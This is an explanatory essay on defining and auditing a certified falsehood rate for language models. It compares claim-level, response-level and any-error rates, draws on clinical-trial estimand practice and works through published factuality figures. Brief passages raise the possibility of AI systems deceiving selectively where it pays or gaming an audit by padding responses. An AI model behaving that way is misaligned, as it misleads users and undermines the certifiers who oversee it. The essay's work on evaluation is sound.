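# How to define a certified falsehood rate for language model output

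## What a certified falsehood rate is and what its definition must fix

A certified falsehood rate is an upper limit, vouched for by an outside body, on how often a language model states falsehoods. A certificate might read, "This model states falsehoods at a rate below 2%." Buyers could use such figures to compare models, and a regulator could set a ceiling for, say, medical advice. But this wording leaves open whether the 2% is a share of the model's statements of fact, its answers, or its conversations. It also leaves open whether a literally true but misleading answer counts as a falsehood. Two careful auditors who agree on every fact in the same transcripts can therefore report very different rates.

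### The proposal to certify truthful AI

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe how such certification might work. When they wrote it, OpenAI's GPT-3 made many false statements, but these were mostly harmless because people knew not to trust the model and its errors served no purpose. They worried about later systems that would choose, from many plausible statements, the one most likely to close a sale. They propose a standard of truthfulness and two kinds of institution to uphold it. A certifier would test a system before release and pass it only if it met the standard, and an adjudicator would rule on particular statements after release, when somebody complained. Certification could be voluntary, with developers displaying the certificate to attract customers, or compulsory across an app store, an industry or a whole country.

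A certifier needs something definite to test for. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to be truthful in a broad sense, which includes not misleading people with true statements and being open about the limits of one's knowledge, but they think that standard is too vague to hold a developer to. They therefore start with a narrower standard, avoiding false statements, and adjust it in two ways. First, because nobody has a complete list of what is false, the standard targets statements that are unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood depends on the context, and a claim that is probably true can still fail if the system stated it with far more confidence than it deserved. Second, the standard excludes errors that no AI system of the day could have caught, because penalising a system for them would be unfair. The standard therefore targets negligent falsehoods, which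 are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system should have been able to recognise as such.

Their example is an AI system that sells hats and claims they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all other AI systems in the same trade would have given a more truthful answer or admitted that they did not know. The standard compares the system with others because a test based on what the system itself could work out would reward a company for deploying a weak one.

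An auditor can apply this test without knowing what the model "believes", and Evans and colleagues argue that a standard should work this way. A standard of honesty would let a system state only what it believes, but there is no agreed way to read beliefs off a language model. A developer who wanted room to lie could also build a system too opaque for anyone to check. Worse, if training rewards false statements and the honesty check works, training favours a system that comes to believe the falsehoods. A large system with many parts can also behave like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats what colleagues know to be untrue. A standard based on harm avoids the question of belief, but someone has to trace what each statement led to, which is expensive and misses victims who never learn that they were deceived.

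A count of false statements does not distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate lies, so a system with an excellent average could still deceive in the one situation where it would benefit from doing so. Evans and colleagues recognize this, and would have certifiers also search for a system's worst falsehoods and test for honesty. For an average rate, though, a standard based only on what the system stated has a large practical advantage, because the transcript contains most of what the auditor has to judge.

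For the rate itself, they suggest averaging the number of negligent falsehoods over some distribution of inputs, but they do not settle on a denominator. They list "per claim, per word, per question answered, or per conversation" and recommend none of the four, remarking only that a combination might be harder to game.

### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Statisticians call the missing piece an estimand, which is the exact quantity a study is meant to measure. An estimator is a method for approximating that quantity, and an estimate is the number the method produces.

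Suppose someone wants to know how long the drive to work takes and times ten trips. Nine take 30 minutes and one, delayed by an accident, takes 80. If the estimand is the average weekday trip, the natural estimator is the mean of the ten times, and the estimate is 35 minutes. A neighbour who wants to know how long the typical trip takes will use the median, the middle value, and get 30. A third person, who must never be late, will plan around the 80. All three calculated correctly. Timing another hundred trips would make each figure more reliable, but the figures would still differ because the three people asked different questions. If the road was shut one morning and the driver stayed at home, someone must also decide whether to count that as no trip or as a very long one, because more timing can't settle it.

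### How clinical trials came to write the target down

Drug trials have a problem similar to the closed road. Patients may stop taking the drug, switch to another, take extra medication or die. Trialists call these intercurrent events, and each one changes what the later measurements mean. If a patient on a trial painkiller needs an additional pill, the trialists can use the pain score as it stands, which measures the effect of putting people on the drug whatever else they take. They can estimate what the score would have been if the extra pill had not been available. Or they can count the need for the pill as a failure of the drug. These approaches answer different questions, and a drug can look good on one and poor on another.

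In November 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common rules, adopted a guideline known as E9(R1) to deal with this. The American edition is FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the guideline, whoever plans a trial should write down its estimand, which has five attributes:

- the treatments under comparison
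- the population of patients that the question is about
- the variable, or endpoint, to measure for each patient
- the summary over the whole population, such as a difference between two averages
- the strategy for each kind of intercurrent event

Trialists start from the clinical question, derive the estimand, and only then choose a method of analysis. The guideline warns against letting the method, or the data that are easy to collect, determine the estimand. The FDA's version is a recommendation, not law, but regulators in Europe, North America and parts of Asia now expect applications to include an estimand. The trial-protocol template in ICH's *Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonised Protocol (CESHARP)* (2025) became final in November 2025.

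In *Estimands in published protocols of randomised trials*, Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2021) reviewed 50 protocols and found that none explicitly described the estimand for its main outcome. In *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are*, Cro, Kahan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 255 trials in six leading medical journals and found that none clearly stated every attribute of the estimand.

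It is less clear whether the guideline has fixed the problem. In *Are estimands being correctly used?*, Clark, Wicentowski and colleagues (2025) searched 29,212 applications to the UK body that oversees ethical review of trials. The number of protocols that tried to define an estimand rose from about three a year to 23 in the year after adoption, but the proportion that did it correctly barely changed. The most common outright mistake, in 35 of 81 protocols, was to define the population as the patients the analysis would include rather than the patients the question was about. It is easy to make the same mistake in a falsehood audit. An auditor who defines the population as "all claims that our fact-checkers managed to verify" has let the method determine the question and has excluded the claims that were too hard to check.

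### The same idea in AI evaluation

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, applied the framework to AI. Their version of the estimand has four components: the scope (which uses the evaluation is meant to cover), the handling of data (including disagreements between human labellers), the metric for each item, and the method of aggregating the items into one figure. They argue for it by pointing to what they call rank reversals, in which an evaluation ranks the worse of two models first.

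One of their cases concerns a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on whether language models follow formatting instructions. They compared two small models that are now long out of date:

| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 45% |

Which model is better depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. With three easy questions to every hard one, Llama wins 75% to 71%. With three hard questions to every easy one, Mistral wins 54% to 49%. The benchmark's builders never specified the range of formatting tasks it represents, so there is no fact about which ranking is right. Binette and Reiter attribute this to an estimand that was too vague for the purpose.

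In Binette and Reiter's other two cases, the target was clear but the estimator failed. A standard technique for choosing between two predictors of Californian house prices picked the worse one 75% of the time, even though its typical error was around $200,000, compared with $74,000 for the better one. The samples tended to leave out a few extreme districts where the worse model's predictions were far off, in some cases minus several million dollars. A face-sorting test on 10 people picked the worse model 66% of the time, because 10 people offer far fewer chances for a mix-up than the 40 the models had to sort. These cases still support writing down the estimand, because Binette and Reiter found the fault by spelling out the population and the metric.

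Binette and Reiter also describe an earlier project of Binette's, on a system that works out which patents belong to the same inventor. The human checkers could start from the system's own answers, and they corrected only the more obvious errors. Binette and Reiter hold that the study therefore estimated the gap between the system's output and a lightly corrected copy of it, and that the write-up should have named this gap as the target rather than reporting accuracy with a note about possible bias. Fact-checkers who start from the sources a language model cites would have much the same problem.

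*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, also distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without stating which they mean. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A certificate is nearly always about the second, because buyers want to know how truthful a model is beyond the auditor's own list of questions.

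### The decisions that a falsehood rate needs

Three terms make the list easier to state. A claim is one statement of fact from a response that an auditor can judge true or false by itself. A response is everything the model says in reply to one user message. A session is one continuous conversation or agent task (a job that the model carries out over many steps), and it contains one or more responses. Whoever writes the certificate then has to decide on:

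1. The population of uses. Which users, tasks and languages does the rate cover, and in what proportions? Evans and colleagues count it among the main difficulties of certification that test inputs have to resemble real use.
2. The unit, which may be the claim, the response or the session.
3. The statements that count. Opinions, predictions and lines of fiction all look like statements of fact on the page.
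4. The scoring of doubtful cases, such as a refusal to answer, a claim softened by "probably", a half-truth, or a claim that nobody can check.
5. The reference standard, meaning the evidence and the rule by which an auditor calls a claim true or false. A certifier has no direct access to the truth, only to what it is prepared to accept as true. Whether a falsehood must also be negligent belongs here too.
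6. The weights. A wrong drug dose and a wrong middle name are both false, and someone has to decide whether they count the same.
7. The aggregation. The auditor can pool all claims together, work out a share for each response and average the shares, or count the responses that contain any falsehood at all.

None of these has a neutral default. If the certificate doesn't specify one of them, the auditor has to choose when the case comes up, and that choice becomes part of the definition without anyone having defended it.

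### The example audit

A small invented audit shows how much each decision matters. An auditor has collected fifty statements from two sessions of two responses each and sorted them as follows. A "plain" claim is an unhedged statement of fact that the auditor could check and that is not hard to interpret.

| Session | Response | Plain claims | False plain claims | Other statements | All statements |
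|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 | 1 literally true but misleading | 3 |
| 1 | B | 20 | 1 (minor) | 3 unverifiable | 23 |
| 2 | C | 5 | 2 (1 major, 1 critical) | 2 opinions | 7 |
| 2 | D | 13 | 0 | 4 hedged, 2 of them with false content | 17 |
| Total | 4 responses | 40 | 3 | 10 | 50 |

The hedged statements in D have the form "the bridge probably opened in 1931". In two of the four, the claim after "probably" is false. The auditor found no adequate evidence for or against the unverifiable statements in B. The misleading statement in A is literally accurate but would leave most readers with a false belief.

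Nobody disputes that three of the plain claims are false. Two of them, including the critical one, are in C, which has only five plain claims. The third is a minor error in B, which has twenty.

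## Choosing the unit: claims or responses

Evans and colleagues listed several possible denominators for a falsehood rate and left the choice open. In the example audit, three of the 40 plain claims are false, which gives a rate of 7.5%, 11.25% or 50%, depending on what the auditor divides by and when. The auditor can calculate all three rates from the plain claims alone, before deciding what to do with the other ten statements.

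### Four quantities from three errors

Suppose an audit covers n responses. Response i contains mᵢ claims, of which fᵢ are false. Σ means a sum over all responses.

| Quantity | Formula | Example audit |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled claim rate | Σfᵢ / Σmᵢ | 3/40 = 7.5% |
| Response-average rate | (1/n) × Σ(fᵢ/mᵢ) | (0% + 5% + 40% + 0%)/4 = 11.25% |
| Any-falsehood rate | (number of responses with fᵢ ≥ 1)/n | 2/4 = 50% |
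| Mean number of falsehoods per response | Σfᵢ / n | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The pooled claim rate is the share of all 40 claims that are false, while the response-average rate is the mean of the four responses' shares of false claims. The any-falsehood rate is the share of responses with at least one false claim, so response B, with one minor error among 20 claims, counts the same as response C, where two of the five claims are wrong. The mean number of falsehoods is a count rather than a percentage, so it can exceed 1.

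The pooled claim rate times the average number of claims per response gives the mean number of falsehoods per response (7.5% × 10 = 0.75 in the audit). The any-falsehood rate is always at least the response-average rate and at most the mean number of falsehoods. This is because each response with a false claim adds exactly 1 to the count of faulty responses, at most 1 to the sum of the shares (a share can't exceed 100%), and at least 1 to the number of falsehoods. In the audit, the response-average rate is 11.25%, the any-falsehood rate is 50%, and the mean number of falsehoods is 0.75.

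Every quantity except the pooled claim rate also needs a rule for responses that contain no claims, such as a poem. Suppose the auditor had collected a poem as a fifth response. Leaving it out changes nothing. Counting it as a response with no errors lowers the response-average rate to 9%, the any-falsehood rate to 40% and the mean number of falsehoods to 0.6, while the pooled claim rate stays at 7.5%. A model that people use mostly for poetry would then look very truthful. For a certificate about factual answers, it seems better to leave such responses out, but the definition has to state the rule.

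### Why the two averages differ

The pooled claim rate is also an average of the four responses' shares, but it weights each response by its number of claims. Response B has half the claims, so it gets half the weight, while Response C gets an eighth. The response-average rate gives each response a quarter of the weight. This raises the figure because C, which has by far the highest share of false claims, now counts for more.

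The exact gap is the covariance between a response's length and its share of false claims, divided by the average length:

pooled claim rate − response-average rate = Cov(mᵢ, fᵢ/mᵢ) / (average of mᵢ)

In the audit, the covariance is −0.375 and the average length is 10 claims. Dividing the first by the second gives −3.75 percentage points, the difference between 7.5% and 11.25%. The covariance is negative because the short responses had higher error rates on average. If length and error rate had been uncorrelated, the two rates would have been equal, however much the responses varied in length.

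Medical statisticians know this problem from cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment instead of individual people. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, distinguish the participant-average effect, which gives every patient equal weight, from the cluster-average effect, which gives every hospital equal weight. They illustrate the difference with an invented trial:

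| Clusters | Participants in each | Effect of the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 small | 10 | 5 |
| 3 large | 100 | 1 |

The effect is 1.4 when averaged over participants and 3 when averaged over clusters. In a falsehood audit, claims are like the participants (patients) and responses are like the clusters (hospitals). The pooled claim rate therefore corresponds to the participant average, and the response-average rate to the cluster average.

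Kahan and colleagues use the term informative cluster size for any association between the size of a cluster and its outcomes. In one form, large and small hospitals have different outcomes but the treatment helps equally in both. In the other, the effect of the treatment itself depends on hospital size. The first form does not affect a trial that reports a simple difference between treated and untreated patients, because the hospitals' different starting points cancel out. A falsehood rate for a single model is not a difference, so nothing cancels, and a correlation between response length and error rate is enough to make the average over claims differ from the average over responses.

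In language models, response length could plausibly correlate with the falsehood rate in either direction. A model might give a short, bad answer to an obscure question because it has little relevant information. It might also start a long answer with well-known facts and become less reliable as it goes into detail. An auditor can't assume that these tendencies cancel out.

Trial evidence suggests that the choice of average sometimes matters in practice. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, re-analysed a trial of two thresholds for giving blood transfusions to patients with acute bleeding in the upper gut. The participant and cluster averages differed by more than 10% for 5 of the 17 outcomes. On a self-rated health scale, the estimated benefit was 4.15 points averaged over patients and 2.84 averaged over hospitals. Both estimates were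 very uncertain, and the researchers say only that informative cluster size may explain the differences. Where cluster size is informative, more variation in size generally means a larger gap between the averages. The trial's six hospitals were fairly similar in size, with between 91 and 201 patients each, whereas the longest response in the example audit has ten times as many claims as the shortest.

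In another re-analysis, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, found that the estimated odds ratio ranged from 1.38 to 1.83 depending on the estimand. The p-value went from 0.17 to 0.03, so the effect was statistically significant by the usual standard under only some definitions. The definitions differed in weighting, and also in whether the analyst compares treated and untreated patients within each hospital and then averages, or averages first and then compares. This order usually matters for ratios, though not for simple differences.

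An announcement that a new model makes "a third fewer" false claims than an older one reports a ratio. The auditor could get this ratio by dividing the new model's overall rate by the older model's, or by calculating a ratio for each prompt and averaging the ratios. The per-prompt method would often require dividing by zero, because the older model will have made no errors on many prompts. Kahan and colleagues point out a similar limitation for odds ratios within a single hospital. Dividing the overall rates is the practical option, but the auditor still has to choose which overall rates to use.

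Mixed-effects models, a common tool for grouped data, weight clusters to improve precision. According to Kahan and colleagues, those weights depend on the size of the clusters and on how alike the members of a cluster are. When cluster size is informative, the result matches neither the participant average nor the cluster average, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. An auditor who fits such a model to claims grouped by response may therefore get neither the average over claims nor the average over responses.

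The comparison with hospitals is limited because a hospital's size is mostly settled before the trial begins, whereas a language model determines the length of its own responses. A developer can therefore change the weights in the pooled claim rate by training the model to write more or less, which makes padding possible.

### Converting one rate into the other

A buyer who knows the claim rate will often want to know how many responses contain an error. If every claim has the same probability p of being false, errors are independent of each other, and every response has m claims, then:

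any-falsehood rate = 1 − (1 − p)^m

The response is free of error only if all m claims are true, which happens with probability (1 − p)^m. The table applies the formula to a limit of 2%.

| Claims per response | Responses with an error, if 2% of claims are false | Claim rate needed to keep faulty responses at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.1% |
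| 50 | 64% | 0.04% |

A 2% limit on false claims is the same as a 2% limit on responses containing a falsehood if the model answers in one sentence. If it writes reports with 50 claims each, the limit on responses is about fifty times as strict.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real responses break its assumptions. The example audit has a pooled rate of 7.5% and an average of ten claims per response. If every response had ten claims, the formula would predict errors in 54% of responses. Applying it separately to the actual lengths of 2, 20, 5 and 13 claims gives an average of 47%. Variation in length lowers the result because adding claims to a response that probably already contains an error barely raises its chance of containing one.

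Errors also tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and list of publications wrong. For a given claim rate, clustering leaves more responses without any error. If every response contains m claims and a fraction p of all claims are false, the any-falsehood rate can be as low as p, when every claim in the faulty responses is false, or as high as m × p (up to 100%), when no response contains more than one error. With 2% of claims false and ten claims per response, the rate can be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The auditor therefore has to count the faulty responses, because the any-falsehood rate can't be calculated from the claim rate and average length alone.

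### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

OpenAI published both kinds of rate when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the company's tests, covers gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model that succeeded o3, and gpt-5-main, a faster model that succeeded GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced both. The prompts were representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. A language model with web access looked for factual errors in the responses and classified each error as major or minor. OpenAI had people check claims that this grader had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people did.

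The first three columns of figures below come from the accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last two are calculated from them, on the assumption that the number of correct claims is an average over responses, that the claim rate is pooled, and that every claim was counted as either correct or incorrect. The final column also uses the independence formula above.

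| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Implied false claims per response | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 | 66% |

The figures of 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking don't confirm each other, because the first is an error rate per claim and the second is a rate per response. If 7.2 correct claims are 95.5% of the total, a response contains about 7.5 claims. If errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The published response rate is much lower because it leaves out minor errors, which the claim rate includes.

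Bunching of false claims could hardly explain the gap between 4.8% and 29% by itself. An average response from gpt-5-thinking contains 0.34 false claims. If 4.8% of responses held all the false claims, each of those responses would contain about seven, which is nearly every claim in a response of average length. The true share of responses with some error, major or minor, is probably well above 4.8%, so reading that figure as the chance of finding a mistake in an answer would be badly misleading. Bunching and uneven lengths could bring the true share below 29%, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

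Which of the two older models did better depends on the unit. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim (12.7% against 12.9%) but slightly worse per response (22.0% against 20.6%), possibly because it made more claims per response, about 8.8 to GPT-4o's 7.8, and so had more chances to get something wrong. Its errors may also have been more serious or more spread out across responses. The chart gives no error bars or sample size, so both differences could be noise, and they don't show that either model was more truthful. Even so, GPT-4o would have passed a certificate with a hard per-response limit between 20.6% and 22.0%, and o3 would have failed.

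Even where every measure shows an improvement, the size of the improvement varies:

| Comparison | Fall in incorrect claims | Fall in false claims per response (implied) | Fall in responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% | 70% | 78% |
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% | 38% | 44% |

Part of the gain for gpt-5-main came from making fewer claims. Its responses contained about 6.5 on average, against 7.8 for GPT-4o, which reduces errors per response even if the claims are no more reliable. The number of correct claims also fell, from 6.8 to 5.9. OpenAI was right to report that number, because without it readers couldn't tell whether a model had become more accurate or more terse. The remaining difference between the last two columns could come from major errors falling faster than minor ones, or from errors becoming more concentrated in a few responses.

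Measured rates can differ even when the unit is the same. On three sets of public test prompts that ask for facts about people, objects and concepts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* puts gpt-5-thinking at 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% of claims, compared with 4.5% on ChatGPT traffic. The model could browse in both cases, but the prompts and grading procedure differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap reflects the questions people actually ask.

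### How the published unit has shifted since

OpenAI's later releases make the figures hard to follow over time. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported all errors per claim and major errors per response. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 Thinking's hallucination rate, which OpenAI had earlier defined as a share of claims, was below 1% in each of five fields, including law and current events. OpenAI's announcement the same day, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reported that 93.9% of the model's answers with search were free of errors, so 6.1% had at least one.

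The unit could account for the whole difference between "below 1%" and "6.1%", although the prompts also differed. At 7.5 claims per response, a claim rate of 0.8% would put an error in about 6% of responses. OpenAI added a note to the announcement that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level ones because most responses contain many claims. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement whether its "errors" include minor ones.

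In March 2026 the company reported both units for a newer model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The prompts were ones on which users had flagged factual mistakes. At least three explanations fit these numbers:

- GPT-5.4 may have written longer answers. If few responses contained more than one error, about 22% more claims per response would be enough.
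- The length may have stayed the same while errors were common. If GPT-5.2 averaged about one and a half independent false claims per response, removing a third of them would still leave most of the faulty responses with at least one.
- GPT-5.4 may have removed errors mainly from responses that had several.

A user who needs an answer without mistakes sees an 18% improvement in every case. The developer would have to do different work depending on which explanation is right, and can't tell which it is from the two percentages.

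By May 2026 OpenAI had changed the response measure in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) counts a response as faulty if it contains any factual error, and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) keeps this rule. The new measure matches the claim rate better, since both now include minor errors. But the newer response rates are not comparable with the 4.8% of August 2025, because both the definition and the prompts changed. OpenAI now selects difficult prompts, including past failures and high-stakes medical, legal and financial questions, and warns that the rates do not represent ordinary use.

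Reported results can still leave the unit unclear. OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol cut "factual error rates" by roughly 60% on all three of its prompt sets, but doesn't specify in that sentence whether it means claims, responses or both.

### Which unit suits which user

Kahan and colleagues recommend starting from the purpose of the study. If a hospital programme is meant to save lives, the average over patients is the natural choice, because it gives the effect on the population. If a programme is meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest. The same approach works for falsehoods, but there are more than two quantities to choose from.

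The pooled claim rate suits users who extract individual facts from responses. A business that uses a model to fill a database with company addresses and founding dates wants to know what share of the entries will be wrong, and it doesn't care which response an entry came from. The rate is also fairly easy to interpret when responses vary in length, since the chance of error per claim doesn't automatically rise as a response gets longer.

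The best argument against the pooled rate is that nearly everyone who uses a model asks a question and acts on the answer. Response C told a patient five things, two of them false and one of those critical. The 13 accurate statements that response D gave someone else don't help that patient. Long responses can also dominate the result. If D had contained 130 true claims instead of 13, the pooled rate would have been 3/157, or 1.9%, and the model would have met a 2% limit with the same three falsehoods. A rate per word, which Evans and colleagues also listed, shares this weakness and would fall even if the model used more words to state the same facts.

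The response-average rate gives each question equal weight, whether it calls for a short answer or an essay, so it suits a service that wants to know how unreliable a typical answer is. But it gives errors unequal weight. One more false claim in response A, which has two claims, would raise the rate by 12.5 percentage points, while one more in response B, which has 20, would raise it by 1.25. It is hard to defend treating a falsehood as ten times as important because the model said little else. The average of 11.25% also doesn't match the share of false claims in any audited response. Two responses had no errors and one was 40% wrong.

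The any-falsehood rate is much closer to what matters for somebody who has to rely on a whole response. A lawyer who files a document drafted by a model needs every citation in it to be real. An airline that sends a model's replies to customers without reading them first needs every statement in them to be correct. In both cases one error can cause trouble, however many of the other statements are correct.

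The objection to the any-falsehood rate is that it penalizes thoroughness. A model that answers a medical question by explaining the options and their risks has more chances to make an error than one that gives a single safe sentence. The rate also barely distinguishes between models when responses are long. If each response contains 100 claims and errors are independent, a model with 5% false claims and one with 10% would both have errors in more than 99% of their responses. Counting only major errors, as OpenAI did in 2025, helps with this, but the auditor then needs a reliable way to tell major errors from minor ones.

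The mean number of falsehoods per response is useful for planning. An editor who has to correct 1,000 responses like those in the audit should expect about 750 errors, and a regulator can multiply the mean by the volume of use to estimate how many falsehoods a model produces. The mean also still distinguishes between models when their any-falsehood rates have reached 100%. However, it doesn't account for how much useful information the responses contain, so a model that writes ten times as much at the same level of accuracy has a mean ten times as high. A few responses with many falsehoods can also account for most of the total.

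For a general-purpose chatbot, the any-falsehood rate seems the most defensible headline figure, because most people use whole answers. Reports should also include the pooled claim rate and the average number of claims per response, using the same definition of an error for all three. Multiplying the claim rate by the average number of claims gives the mean number of falsehoods per response, but the any-falsehood rate is needed to show how the errors are spread across responses. OpenAI's 2025 chart was missing only one of these figures, the share of responses with an error of any kind.

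## Deciding which statements count as claims of fact

The auditor in the example reached a rate of 7.5% by setting aside ten of the fifty statements. Five of the ten, four hedged and one misleading, assert facts and so need a scoring rule. The other five are the two opinions in response C and the three unverifiable statements in response B, and it isn't obvious that they belong in the count.

Automated fact-checkers differ widely in which statements they count as claims of fact. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compares six methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. One method found a factual claim in 40% of the sentences, another in 99%, and human annotators in 63%. A method that finds claims in nearly every sentence adds opinions and pleasantries to the denominator of the falsehood rate. This lowers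 the rate if the checker marks them true and raises it if the checker marks them false.

### A sorting procedure

An auditor can ask the following questions about each statement in turn. If an answer rules a statement out, any checkable part of it still counts as a claim of fact.

1. Does it belong to a story or role that the user asked for? Leave it out, unless the user could reasonably rely on it outside the story. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, built a fact-checking method that skips fiction, and it extracted only three claims per hundred sentences of creative writing, against about two per sentence in biographies. Mixed cases are harder. In a bedtime story that explains why the sky is blue, the dragon is fiction but the explanation counts. A companion persona can say it grew up in Leeds, but if the user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a human, the answer counts.

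2. Is the model reporting somebody else's words? Count the report, which is true if the person said it. Count the content too if the model endorses it, as in "CNN rightly pointed out". Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that begins "According to CNN", praises solar power, and ends with a forecast that could be either CNN's or the model's. Their method discards sentences it can't disambiguate, which came to as many as 5.4% of the total. In an audit this would reward muddled attribution, so it seems better to treat words as the model's own unless the attribution clearly covers them.

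3. Did the user ask for one side of an argument? The assigned conclusion is not the model's claim, but the supporting facts are, because the user may well repeat them. Suppose a debating student wants a case that the Moon landings were faked. The conclusion stays out. "No astronaut could survive the Van Allen radiation belts" counts, and it is false. The model can still help by attributing such arguments to the people who make them.

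4. Is it a matter of taste? "Basketball is fun" is out. Some evaluative words have a factual reading, though. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a test from an earlier benchmark, FactBench, under which a phrase like "more suitable" can count if it rests on objective grounds such as physics or economics. "Copper is more suitable than steel for household wiring" would pass.

5. Is it a moral or political judgement? Leave out the judgement and keep the facts offered in support. "The death penalty is wrong because it does not deter murder" contains a claim about deterrence, which may turn out to be unverifiable.

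6. Is it a prediction? Count it only if present evidence settles it. Metropolitansky and Larson exclude speculation, such as a sentence about what AI could do for healthcare. But "a total solar eclipse will cross southern Spain on 2 August 2027" is also about the future, and astronomers have already calculated the path, so a wrong date would be a false claim today.

7. Is it advice? "Try to use public transport" is neither true nor false. But suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take and the model replies, "Take up to 8 grams a day." This answers a factual question, and it amounts to the claim that 8 grams is safe, which is twice the usual maximum. If the auditor excluded every imperative, a model could avoid the count by changing its grammar.

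8. Could anyone find evidence for or against it? One claim that Song and colleagues examined was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. It is specific and has a true answer, but the search results never mentioned the two together. Claims like this need a rule of their own.

People can learn to apply these rules, but it takes practice. Metropolitansky and Larson gave three annotators written guidelines with worked examples and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the main study. It was 0.86 for the 82% of sentences on which both annotators felt confident. All three annotators already knew the field, so a certifier with newly hired staff should expect lower agreement at first. The hard examples belong in the published definition,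 because most of the disagreement will be about them.

### Facts inside opinions

The sentence "*Falstaff* is the best of Verdi's thirty operas" expresses a matter of taste, but it also includes the assumption that Verdi wrote thirty operas. The usual count is 26 to 28, depending on whether reworked versions count separately.

Linguists call a background assumption like this a presupposition. A standard test is to deny the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the assumption remains. Someone who says "*Falstaff* is not the best of Verdi's thirty operas" or asks "Is *Falstaff* the best of Verdi's thirty operas?" still assumes that there are thirty. An auditor can deny any opinion in the same way, list the facts that the speaker would still be committed to, and write each one as a separate claim. Here the claims are that *Falstaff* is an opera by Verdi (true) and that Verdi wrote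 thirty operas (false). If one of the two opinions in response C had this form, the pooled claim rate would rise from 3/40 to 4/42, or 9.5%.

Sometimes the false assumption comes from the user. If someone asks, "Which is the best of Verdi's thirty operas?" and the model answers "*Falstaff*", the model leaves the mistake uncorrected without repeating it. It seems fairer to count only what the model's own words presuppose, and to treat the failure to correct the user as a possible case of misleading by omission.

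Picking out the checkable parts of a sentence works better than accepting or rejecting the whole sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson's own method, Claimify, rewrites sentences that mix checkable and uncheckable content, keeping only the checkable part, before it extracts claims. From a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and drops "mind blowing". They scored how well the extracted claims kept the checkable parts of each sentence and left out the rest. The full method scored 83.7 out of 100. The score fell to 74.7 when they replaced the rewriting with a step that only accepted or rejected whole sentences, and to 54.4 when they used neither.

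Their rules are arguably too strict in one place. A language model extracted the claim that light always travels at a constant speed from a sentence about Einstein's recognition that it does. They marked this as an error, reasoning that the sentence only reports Einstein's view. But "recognised", like "discovered" and "proved", commits the speaker to the truth of what follows, whereas "believed" and "argued" don't. An auditor who ignores this difference would let a model assert almost anything by saying that a famous person discovered it.

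### Whether moral judgements can be false

Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Moral realists hold that it states a fact, which would remain a fact even if everyone thought otherwise. Expressivists hold that it expresses disapproval, as booing does, and is therefore neither true nor false. Error theorists, most famously J. L. Mackie, hold that a person who says it is trying to state a moral fact, but that there are no moral facts, so the sentence is false. Relativists hold that it is true or false only relative to the standards of a person or society.

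Each view has a serious difficulty. Realists have to explain what kind of fact wrongness is and how anyone detects it. Expressivists have to explain why moral sentences work in arguments just as factual ones do. For example, "If lying is wrong, then paying someone to lie is wrong" expresses no disapproval of lying, but together with "lying is wrong" it entails that paying someone to lie is wrong. Error theorists have to accept that "torture is wrong" is false, and relativists find it hard to say what two societies disagree about when one condemns the other.

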